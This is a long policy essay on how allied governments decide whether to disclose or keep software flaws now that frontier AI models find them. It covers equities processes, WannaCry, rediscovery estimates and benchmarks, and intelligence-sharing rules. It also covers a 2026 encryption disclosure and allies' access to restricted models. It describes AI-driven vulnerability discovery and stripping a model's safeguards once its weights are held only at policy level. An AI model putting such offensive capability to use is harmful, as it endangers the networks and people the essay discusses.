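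In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed hackers' back doors from hundreds of mail servers in the United States. A judge had approved the operation, which was meant to protect the servers' owners, but the FBI did not ask them first, and many learned of it only afterwards. One can still call this defence if a court may consent on an owner's behalf, but an American court has no obvious power to do so for an owner in Germany.

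Consent separates defensive from offensive work most clearly when an ally has invited a team in. US Cyber Command sends what it calls "hunt forward" teams to search partners' networks for intruders, and one was in Ukraine in the weeks before Russia's 2022 invasion. The invitation makes the work defensive as long as the team stays within the limits the host has set. But the team also learns how the network is laid out and where it is weak, information its own country's intelligence agencies would want.

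Frontier models complicate the consent test. If the visitors' model finds a zero-day in a commercial product on the host's network, the host's consent to the search does not settle who may keep the flaw. Consent is the best of the three tests for judging operations, and states could build an agreement on it. It does not help much in deciding what someone may do with knowledge of a flaw, because the same flaw exists on every network that runs the product, and no single owner can consent for all of them.

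### Sharing the defensive findings and keeping the rest

The proposal to share defensive findings and withhold offensive ones is mostly about this kind of knowledge. It assumes that findings are either defensive or offensive, that sharing the defensive ones reveals nothing about the offensive ones, and that a flaw a government does not disclose will stay secret.

One objection to the first assumption is that a report of an unpatched flaw can be used for attack or defence, depending on what someone later decides to do with it. Defenders of the proposal can fairly reply that a government can tell an ally which setting to change, or how to recognise an attack, without revealing the flaw, as governments do. But a skilled reader can infer from advice to switch off a feature where to look for the flaw, and a frontier model can do much of the searching. Withholding the flaw does separate defensive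 from offensive use, but the separation may not last long.

A problem with the second assumption is that partners can learn from what an agency doesn't report. If it reports dozens of flaws in mail servers but none in a popular make of router, its partners may guess why. They would learn more if the agency refused to answer a direct question about the router.

However, an agency can hide its reports among many others. The NCSC was among the top five finders in Microsoft's reward scheme for reported flaws in 2018, according to Tech Monitor, and a handful of government reports would be hard to notice among the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's members had found by June 2026. This argument is convincing for reports sent to a developer, but weaker when one agency reports directly to another, because the recipient knows who sent each report and can count them. NATO members face a similar problem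 when they offer the alliance the results of their own attacks but not the methods.

Whether a kept flaw stays secret is partly a question of numbers. It also depends on how governments choose which flaws to keep.

### How governments decide what to keep

The procedure for that choice is the vulnerabilities equities process, "equities" being the competing interests at stake. The American version grew out of a cyber security initiative that President George W. Bush ordered in 2008, and became formal policy in 2010, according to OODA Loop. The White House published an unclassified charter on 15 November 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers had by then leaked a collection of top-secret NSA attack tools, as Dark Reading (2017) recalled, and outsiders were demanding to know how the government handled such things. Under the charter, a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known goes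 through these steps:

1. The agency that found the flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. Those with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, their technical experts try to settle the matter.
4. If the experts fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by vote if it cannot reach a consensus. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and State as well as Defense and the CIA.
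5. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the developer normally hears within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again every year.

The board also has options between full disclosure and secrecy. It can share protective advice without revealing the flaw, or tell allied governments about the flaw at a classified level. If a foreign partner supplied the flaw under an agreement that restricts its use, the agreement can override the board's normal decision.

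Britain published its own Equities Process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws in November 2018. Tech Monitor describes three bodies. A technical panel of experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, examines each flaw. Hard cases go to an Equity Board, which is usually chaired by someone from the NCSC and brings in other departments as needed. An oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive checks that the process works and advises on decisions the board refers upward. The chief executive is the final arbiter, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*. The experts consider whether anyone can fix the flaw, how much intelligence it would yield, and how likely someone else is to find and exploit it.

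Both processes favour disclosure by default. Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that his agency released more than 90 per cent of the flaws it found, but that releasing every one would leave it without tools. The few flaws an agency keeps are likely to be the most powerful, so the percentage is less reassuring than it sounds. *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, by the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord, objects that the British decision-makers come almost exclusively from the intelligence world. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* reported a counterargument from Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director. He argued that if the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the spies would still look for flaws and the NCSC would be much less likely to hear of them.

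Britain does have an outside check. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the use of surveillance powers, also oversees these decisions. *The Equities Process*, published by the Commissioner's office (IPCO), dates the legal basis for this second role to December 2022.

Britain and the United States treat harm to allies differently. The British criteria explicitly cover both the risk to "the UK and its allies" of leaving a flaw open and the effect that disclosure might have on partners' operations, so allies' interests can count both for and against disclosure. The American charter deals mainly with harm to American agencies, businesses and consumers. Its heading on international partnerships covers the effect on US relations if others learned that Washington had known of the flaw, which concerns embarrassment more than injury to allies. However, Admiral Mike Rogers, who then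 ran the NSA, testified in 2014 that the default was to disclose flaws in products "used by the US and its allies".

Other Five Eyes members put their own countries first more explicitly. CSE, Canada's signals intelligence agency, bases its decisions "exclusively" on what best protects Canada and Canadians. It also considers whether an ally supplied the flaw and has already assessed it, but that assessment is not much use to Canadians if the ally considered only its own citizens. The *Responsible release principles* of ASD, CSE's Australian counterpart, have the single objective of keeping Australia and Australians safe. None of the four countries has published an arrangement that gives an ally a vote.

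### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The best-known flaw that a government kept secret for its own use was in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The NSA used its exploit for the flaw, EternalBlue, for more than five years, former officials told the Washington Post in 2017. When the agency realised that the Shadow Brokers might have the exploit, it told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May, attackers whom the American and British governments later identified as North Korean built it into WannaCry, a program that scrambled a computer's files, demanded payment and spread to other machines on its own.

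British hospitals were among the victims. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts in England. It estimated that hospitals and clinics cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. In five areas, patients had to travel further for emergency care. An American agency had kept the flaw secret for reasons of American security, and that decision contributed to the disruption of patients' care in a close ally.

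Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, concluded that governments should report flaws to developers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. But disclosure only protects hospitals that install the resulting patches. Microsoft's patch was two months old when WannaCry struck, and the infected trusts were running versions of Windows that they had not patched or that Microsoft no longer supported. Even so, a warning in 2012 would have given hospitals five years instead of two months, and Microsoft was still issuing free patches for Windows XP at that time. Britain, as a Five Eyes partner, probably also received some of the intelligence that EternalBlue produced. As far as is publicly known, no British official had the chance to decide whether that intelligence was worth the disruption.

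Euronews (2018) presented the British process as a way to prevent another WannaCry. The process might do so if officials give enough weight to the risk of losing control of a flaw. The North Koreans behind WannaCry did not need to discover the flaw they used, because someone else had already stolen it.

### How long a kept flaw stays secret

A simple sum shows what is at stake. Let *r* be the chance that somebody else finds a kept flaw in any given month. If *r* stays constant, the flaw survives one month with probability 1 − *r* and twelve months with probability (1 − *r*)¹², so the chance that others find it within a year is

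1 − (1 − *r*)¹².

The rates below are illustrative and do not come from measurements.

| Monthly chance *r* | Found within 6 months | Found within 1 year | Found within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 71% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 92% |

The same calculation can include theft. If there is also a 1 per cent chance each month that someone steals or leaks the flaw, a flaw with *r* = 1 per cent has a 21 per cent chance of getting out within a year, rather than 11 per cent. Agencies also keep more than one flaw. With twenty flaws, *r* = 1 per cent for each and no thefts, the chance that outsiders find at least one within a year is 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 91 per cent, if the discoveries are independent. In 2019 the British commissioner questioned how far GCHQ was assessing this combined risk when it decided on each flaw separately.

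Two studies from 2017 estimated rates of rediscovery. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private source. They estimated that outsiders publicly disclose about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and the Android phone system, and put rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent a year. Part of the gap is probably due to the choice of software, because many people search browsers for flaws. Both estimates are for rediscovery by human searchers.

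Maintainers now report that different people often find the same bug. Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's security list, wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that the list used to receive two or three reports a week and was now getting five to ten a day. Different people were reporting the same bug every day, which had never happened before. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May of "enormous duplication", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. The kernel's developers have since changed their rules so that anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance must treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day".

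This is the strongest evidence that *r* has risen, but it comes from one heavily searched project and people who often use the same tools. Controlled tests give a more mixed picture. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten cheap models four attempts to rediscover each of 95 real flaws that their company's AI system had found. The best model found 65. In the runs where the models also received a short briefing on the code, the ten models together found 84 of the flaws, only 21 of which every model found. Because the models miss partly different flaws, one model may find a flaw that another misses. The search was also inexpensive, as twelve passes split among three of the models found 70 flaws for $66.

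The test makes rediscovery look easier than it is, because the models received the files that contained the flaws and the set included only flaws that another AI system had already found. Results also varied widely by programming language, with a typical model finding 81 per cent of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31 per cent of those in C. Much of the internet's basic software is written in C, and an intelligence agency might particularly want to keep flaws in C code secret.

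Flaws linked to Mythos Preview proved harder still to find. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), which also gave the models the right file, GPT-5.5 found two of six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none. Chance also affects what a model finds. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 85 per cent of the flaws that models reported and a conventional scanner had also found turned up in all five runs. Only 14 per cent of the models' other reports did, though some of those were presumably mistaken. A single search may therefore be enough to find an obvious flaw, while many searches may miss an obscure one.

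None of these tests gives a value for *r*, which also depends on how often people use a model to search the right code. A reasonable guess is that *r* is now well above the 2017 figures for popular open-source software and closer to them for obscure or closed products. It probably jumps whenever a stronger model comes out. If so, agencies that keep flaws secret will tend to lose several at once. Open models allow more people to search. Aspen Digital reported that a researcher has already used Kimi K3 to find new flaws in real software.

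It also matters who finds the flaw. If a friendly researcher finds it first, the developer patches it and the government loses a tool, but nobody else need come to harm. At *r* = 10 per cent, with one finder in ten hostile, the chance that a hostile finder comes first within the year is about 7 per cent. At *r* = 1 per cent, with half the finders hostile, it is about 6 per cent. The danger to the public is similar in both cases, but at the higher *r* the government will probably lose its tool within the year. Evidence from early 2026 fits this less alarming view. The security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws that people found with AI's help in the first half of the year. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, which CyberScoop reports was about the usual rate. However, none of the major flaw-hunting models was available for that whole period.

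So the case for keeping flaws weakens mainly because they are worth less. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the same prospect from the point of view of government hackers. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber security policy in the Obama White House, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the American process must change because of the coming flood of AI-found flaws. The annual review is one candidate for change, because at *r* = 10 per cent, others would more likely than not have found a kept flaw within seven months, well before the board looked at it again.

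Researchers at CSIS go further, recommending that the US government keep none of the flaws it discovers while reviewing new models before their release, since a rival could find the same flaws within months. The government could send them to Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as a Treasury Department clearinghouse, announced in July 2026, that uses AI to find, rank and patch flaws. Because the Pentagon supports Gold Eagle, companies and allies may want a promise that the flaws they submit will not be kept for offensive use.

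Allies that run the same American models over the same software will tend to find the same flaws. Britain might then hide a flaw from the United States that the NSA already knows about. If either country reported the flaw to the software's developer, it could unknowingly end an operation in which the other was using it. The two could avoid this by comparing lists, but each would have to show the other which flaws it has kept secret.

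## How intelligence partners release secrets to one another

Close allies share secrets of this kind under rules that predate computer networks. In March 1946 Britain and the United States agreed to exchange almost everything they learned from foreign communications, including the results of code-breaking. Either country could ask to exclude a subject, and both accepted limits on passing the other's material to third countries. Australia, Canada and New Zealand joined later, and the arrangement became the Five Eyes.

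Intelligence partners still treat a secret as the property of the state that obtained it. An official of that state has to approve each new group of readers, and someone usually has to rewrite the secret before the people who most need it can see it.

### From an intercepted message to a hospital

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages between officers of a foreign intelligence service who have used a frontier model to find an unpatched flaw in a mail program. They plan to use the flaw to break into ministries and hospitals in several allied countries within a month. A network manager at a German hospital could protect the hospital by switching off one feature of the program. The NSA knows which feature, but its analyst cannot call her directly to tell her.

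The analyst first classifies the report by judging how much harm a leak would do. American rules have three levels. Leaking confidential information could damage national security, leaking secret information could do serious damage, and leaking top secret information could do "exceptionally grave" damage. Britain's levels are official, secret and top secret. This report would probably be top secret, because it reveals that the NSA can read the foreign service's messages. Only people with the right clearance may then open it, and only on approved computers in secure rooms. A civilian agency with few cleared staff may have nobody on duty at the weekend who can open it.

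The report then receives a release marking showing which nationalities may read it. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", excludes every ally. REL TO is followed by a list of the countries allowed to receive the report, where FVEY stands for all of the Five Eyes. Each paragraph has its own marking, so an ally may receive a report with some paragraphs removed. American intelligence policy also separates disclosure, which is letting a partner see something, from release, which is giving the partner a copy to keep. Analysts rarely get into trouble for overusing NOFORN but may lose their careers for releasing too much, so they tend to err towards secrecy, and allies cannot complain about reports they do not know exist.

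Even a reader with the right nationality and clearance must have a need to know, meaning that the reader's job requires the information. This rule limits how much one traitor or careless official can give away, but it works only if somebody can predict who will need the information, as the American commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks pointed out in its report. Prediction is especially hard with software flaws. If the flaw is in a mail program, for example, the person who would see the danger at once may be an engineer at the company that makes the program, and she will not ask for a report she doesn't know exists.

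If the report reaches GCHQ, originator control bars Britain from passing it to Germany without American consent, even if Britain repeats the contents in its own assessment. A warning that draws on several countries' intelligence needs the consent of all of them. If five countries each have a 90 per cent chance of answering within a day, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do so is only 59 per cent (0.9⁵).

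Governments have defended the rule in court. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal considered whether to publish seven paragraphs in which judges had summarised American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. The foreign secretary, David Miliband, argued that publishing them would make Washington less willing to share intelligence. The court ordered publication, largely because an American court had already released findings about the treatment. The White House expressed disappointment, and in 2013 Parliament made it much harder to obtain such material through the courts.

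### Rewriting the secret

The usual way to reach people without clearances is a tear line. Intelligence reports once came off teleprinters with a line across the page, and the text below it gave the substance without the source, so that an officer could tear off the lower part and hand it on. Analysts still write such versions. The NSA's report about the mail program might go through these:

| Readers | What they learn | What they do not learn |
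|---|---|---|
| NSA staff with access to the source | the messages, who sent them and how the NSA obtained them | – |
| Cleared analysts in the Five Eyes | which service found the flaw, its targets and its timing | how the NSA obtained the messages |
| Military cyber commands of other allies | a state is preparing to exploit the flaw | which state, and how the NSA knows |
| Civilian agencies and selected companies | which feature to switch off and what traces to look for | who the attacker is and how soon it will act |
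| The public | update the mail program as soon as possible | almost everything else |

The German network manager can act on either of the last two versions. But she cannot tell this warning from the many others she receives, because the writers have removed everything that showed it was urgent. Sometimes they have to remove the most useful detail. If only four foreign officers knew the date of the attack and a warning mentioned it, their service would know where to look for the leak.

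Agencies often mark the restricted version using the Traffic Light Protocol, a voluntary set of labels for sensitive but unclassified information. Recipients may not pass on a warning marked red. They may share an amber warning with colleagues and clients who need it, a green one with their wider professional community, and a clear one with anyone. Ignoring a label is not in itself a crime, but a company that does so may not receive the next warning.

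Frontier models may offer another way to protect the source. Once the NSA knows from the intercept which program contains the flaw, it could use a model to find the flaw again in the code and report it to the developer without mentioning the intercept. Models often rediscover flaws when they start with the right file, and the foreign service would have less reason to suspect a leak now that different people so often find the same bug. The cover story would be less convincing if the flaw were obscure, and the method would not help with other information, such as a list of targets.

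Rewriting can also make a warning less persuasive, because an ally that sees mainly conclusions has to decide how far to trust the people who wrote them. In late 2021 the United States warned its allies that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, acknowledged to Le Monde in March 2022 that France's services had thought an invasion unlikely because Russia would lose too much.

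### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 six Five Eyes cyber security agencies published a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The heads of the national cyber centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom signed it. The acting director of CISA and the head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate signed for the United States. All of the signatories except CISA's acting director belong to signals intelligence agencies, so they could draw on secret material.

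They thought frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyber attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They asked business leaders to understand their risks, put basic security first, give their security chiefs authority and money, and stay involved. Their practical advice, which they acknowledged was not new, was to cut unnecessary internet connections, patch faster, replace unsupported systems, restrict who can log in to critical ones, and rehearse for a breach. They urged defenders to use AI too.

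The agencies named no model, adversary or incident, gave no test results or probabilities, and did not specify what would happen within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took the warning to mean that the hacking abilities of the strongest restricted models would be widely available to the public within the year. Andrew Garbarino, chair of the US House homeland security committee, connected the warning with China, which he thought was months or even weeks away from matching American models. Both readings are possible, and they call for different preparations.

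Secrecy does not explain all of these omissions. British intelligence analysts have a published scale that ties words to probabilities, on which "likely" means roughly 55 to 75 per cent. The NCSC used it in a May 2025 public assessment of AI and cyber threats up to 2027, which judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of intrusions more effective. Joint statements can also be specific. In May 2023 the Five Eyes agencies published a long advisory about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that had broken into American infrastructure. It included the commands the group's operators typed and advice on how to detect them. The June statement was for boards and chief executives, who would have had little use for a list of commands, but a probability would have helped them decide how much to spend.

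Six agencies agreed on the wording of the joint public judgement, so presumably none of them held intelligence that made it look plainly wrong. The judgement will also make it harder for a government that later ignores the danger to claim it did not know.

The Five Eyes cyber agencies' statement is poor evidence of how much they had told one another in private. They could have reached the same conclusion from AISI's published tests of Mythos Preview, and CyberScoop noted that they did not cite classified sources. Each agency may also have had its own evidence. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), a press release about the statement by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, says the centre was already using frontier models and working with their providers.

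If most of the six signatories in June 2026 relied on one agency's evidence, their agreement would add little to that agency's word. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, for example, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested mainly on one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, whom the German foreign intelligence service controlled. The Germans passed on reports of what he said, but American officers could not interview him until 2004. By then, other agencies had treated his false story as established.

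### The cryptography finding of December 2026

In June, the agencies also described their partnership as "deep and transparent". Outsiders got a rare chance to check this at the end of the year, when a discovery about encryption became public. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and its safety depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a useful time. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet.

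The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies began talks with the NSA and CAISI in the summer and that the secret "held for months". According to the article, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and the administration asked them to pause. The NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies may have described general progress first and specific weaknesses later, so the government may not have known about the weaknesses when the talks began.

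On 30 November Anthropic published a different result, a theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Independent experts did not consider the attack practical. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It attributed the warning to private disclosures from AI companies (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Those operators already faced a 1 January deadline under NSA rules (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

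The same day, eight large technology companies backed the NSA's call, while the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that even experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was. The NSA had not told the public whether it was worried about Anthropic's published attack or about something else.

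On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the encryption discovery was separate from Anthropic's published work and affected algorithms already in use. "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," he said (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

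Whitehouse's answers closely fit the rules of originator control. Britain had evidently received more than the NSA's public warning, but it could not disclose the rest and referred questions about the secret to the country that had supplied it. Whitehouse was confident that the finding was valid, which suggests that either British mathematicians had checked it or the NCSC trusted the NSA's judgement. It is unclear from Martin's report which is true.

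The companies followed with a joint statement on 5 December, in which they wrote that the weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They also moved the upgrade of their own systems up to the first half of 2027. They mentioned consulting the US government but no allied one. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, also spoke of cooperation between the companies and the federal government, in a statement that Caputo and colleagues quoted.

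### When the other allies learned of it

Whitehouse's remarks show only that Britain knew by 3 December. It might have learned in the summer or just the day before. If VandeHei is right about the summer talks, the US government knew something was coming at least two months before it warned the public. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, adds from the same account that the NSA went public sooner than the companies had expected. A partner expecting an orderly private briefing may therefore have had little notice.

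The evidence about the other three members of the Five Eyes is thinner. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its own advice, *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026), on 5 December. It could have written this after a classified briefing or after reading the American announcement, so the date is weak evidence of when Ottawa knew.

Many European officials seem to have had little information beyond the public warnings. Zerkalo.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026) cites a Politico report that they had to compare risks and reassure the public while short of reliable information. European governments were consulting one another, and the European Commission was holding internal discussions. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the University of Leuven in Belgium, expected Europe to receive the most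 important information late and wondered whether outsiders would ever see the algorithms. Some European intelligence services may have learned more in private but not been free to tell their civilian colleagues.

How much did the delay matter? Spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them later if they find a way to break the encryption, and the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting data for this purpose. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of the danger. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to replace the old encryption, and *z* the years until an adversary can break it. Some of the data are at risk if

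*x* + *y* > *z*.

If an ally starts *d* years late because nobody warned it, the condition becomes *x* + *y* + *d* > *z*. A foreign ministry that must keep its messages secret for ten years and needs four years to replace its encryption is safe only if the old encryption holds for 14 years. A three-month delay raises that to 14 years and three months. This changes the total very little, though the extra three months of messages might include something important.

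The missing detail, which algorithms were weak, could matter more. If the ministry knew this, and only a quarter of its systems used those algorithms, it might replace those systems in one year instead of four. Without the names, it has to guess or treat every system as equally urgent. The NSA and the companies have a good reason not to publish the names, since an adversary would then know where to look, but that risk is smaller if they tell a trusted ally's cyber agency in secret. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so others may do the same, and an ally without the names would then be no better prepared than anyone else.

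Even so, warnings about encryption are unusually easy to rewrite for release. The remedy, moving to post-quantum cryptography, already existed, and the NSA could recommend it without revealing the weaknesses. An unpatched flaw in a mail program has no such ready-made remedy.

Allies drew different conclusions from the warning. Britain kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must move by the end of 2030. Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines were not optional and said that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that German authorities did not rule out shortening their deadlines. *Fears over AI’s threat to encryption spark a race* (Balakrishnan, McIntyre and Reevely, 2026) reports that, at the time of the warning, Canada planned to move high-priority government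 traffic by 2031 and the rest by 2035. Outsiders cannot tell whether Britain was complacent or Germany overcautious without access to the finding.

Some Europeans object to depending on US intelligence agencies for such judgements at all. Clark and Roussi (2026), in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus*, describe officials and researchers who fear that these agencies will become the final judges of whether Europe's digital infrastructure is secure. One precedent is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA promoted. Researchers found a possible back door in it in 2007, and the US standards institute withdrew it in 2014. But accepting the advice of December 2026 requires less trust, because the US post-quantum standards came out of a public competition in which anyone could attack the candidates, and European cryptographers helped design several of the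 winners.

The companies could in principle have told allies themselves. American classification rules cover information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a private company's mathematical discovery is not classified merely because it is dangerous. Export controls or agreements with the government may still restrict sharing it. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to decide with the US government what to disclose, and British and German agencies had no obvious part in that decision.

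### When governments stop sharing

A state can also stop sharing its secrets for reasons unrelated to protecting sources. In March 2025, days after President Trump and President Zelensky argued on camera at the White House, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed the pause on 5 March. He presented it as a way to find out whether Zelensky was committed to peace, and he expected it to end. The United States lifted the pause on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

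As well as pausing the release of secrets to Ukraine, the US government suspended the country's access to a service that supplied commercial satellite images, which Maxar had taken and Washington had paid for. British newspapers reported that the United States had also told Britain not to pass American intelligence to Kyiv. If so, Washington used originator control to make Britain take part in a decision it had not made. Ukraine is a US partner but not a treaty ally, which probably made the decision easier. A government that reaches frontier models through an American programme could lose access in the same way.

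Recipients can also lose an ally's trust gradually. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services, Erik Akerboom and Peter Reesink, told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more selective about what they shared with American agencies. They decided case by case and watched for signs that politicians were misusing intelligence or that it might contribute to human rights abuses. Both said they still worked well with their American counterparts. Selective sharing is hard for outsiders to measure, because even the recipient sees only what it is sent.

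On 11 November 2025, CNN reported a narrower cut in intelligence sharing. Britain had for years helped the United States find boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, so that the US Coast Guard could stop them and arrest the crews. In September, American forces began destroying such boats and killing the people on board. According to CNN's sources, Britain then stopped supplying intelligence about the boats because it believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the story false and said that nothing had impeded American operations. The British government declined to comment on intelligence matters but called the United States its closest security partner.

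None of these three cases concerned AI, and the evidence for each is different. The American government confirmed its pause and later lifted it in public. The Dutch chiefs spoke on the record but gave no examples. The British case depends on anonymous sources, whom Rubio contradicted.

The legal worry in the British case does apply to cyber operations. Under the international law of state responsibility, a state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act can share responsibility for it. A government that tells an ally about an unpatched flaw or how to enter a foreign network may therefore want to know how the ally will use the information. It could attach a condition, such as defensive use only, but would have trouble checking whether the ally complied.

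Such quarrels do not always spread. Whatever happened over the boats, Britain was still receiving American secrets about encryption a year later.

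## Who gets access to the models

A government that doubts an ally's judgement about a frontier model can run its own tests, whereas with an intercepted message it can do little except ask for more information. To test the model, it needs the consent of the company that owns it and, for the strongest American models in 2026, often the consent of the US government too.

### Four levels of access

Officials use "access" for several arrangements. For example, Norway's defence ministry might want to know whether an American model could break into the network that supplies its bases.

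The ministry can start by reading test results published by other institutes. For example, AISI's tests of Mythos Preview show that the model could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company. But the ministry cannot rerun the test with its own software, and it learns only about the models that another institute could test and chose to write about.

Testing the model through the company gives the ministry more. The model stays on the company's computers, and Norwegian staff send it tasks over the internet. They could build a copy of part of their network and measure how often the model breaks in. The company still decides which version they get and which safeguards are on. It can also read what they send, so the ministry would probably leave the most secret parts of the network out of the copy. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues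 that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

If the ministry uses the model in daily defence, the model reads the ministry's own code and searches its machines. The ministry learns where its systems are weak, and the company may learn this too. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days and says it will use the data only for safety purposes. Anthropic could therefore hold a list of flaws in a Norwegian military network for a month, and American courts can order the company to hand over data.

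Finally, the ministry could hold the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. With a copy on its own computers, it could test the model in secret, remove the safeguards and keep using it whatever the company or Washington decided. The ministry would need expensive hardware and would have to guard the copy, because anyone who stole it could do the same. No ally is publicly known to hold the weights of Mythos or of OpenAI's strongest models.

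### Europe asks for Mythos

In April 2026 most allies had no access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given it mainly to American organisations, and only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it at first, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that on 16 April Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe said the company would release the model to British financial institutions within a week.

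The European Union had no such arrangement. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing, citing short notice (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5. The Commission welcomed the offer on 11 May and said it would like something similar from Anthropic, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). IAPP reported that a Commission spokesman told reporters the EU's AI Office would gain enforcement powers in August and would then secure access to Mythos if needed.

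At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA could not use the model yet, although some reports treated the offer as access. A source told Agence Europe that the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements. Heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reports that they were negotiating how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

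On 9 June, before they had finished, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic supplied it to Glasswing members in collaboration with the US government.

### The order of 12 June

Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). As Anthropic described it, the order made no exception for allies, so it also applied to analysts at GCHQ.

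The order could apply to people in Anthropic's own offices because of American rules on "deemed exports". Under these rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, since the person could take the knowledge home. For example, if a Canadian engineer in San Francisco opens the plans of a restricted product, her employer has exported them to Canada.

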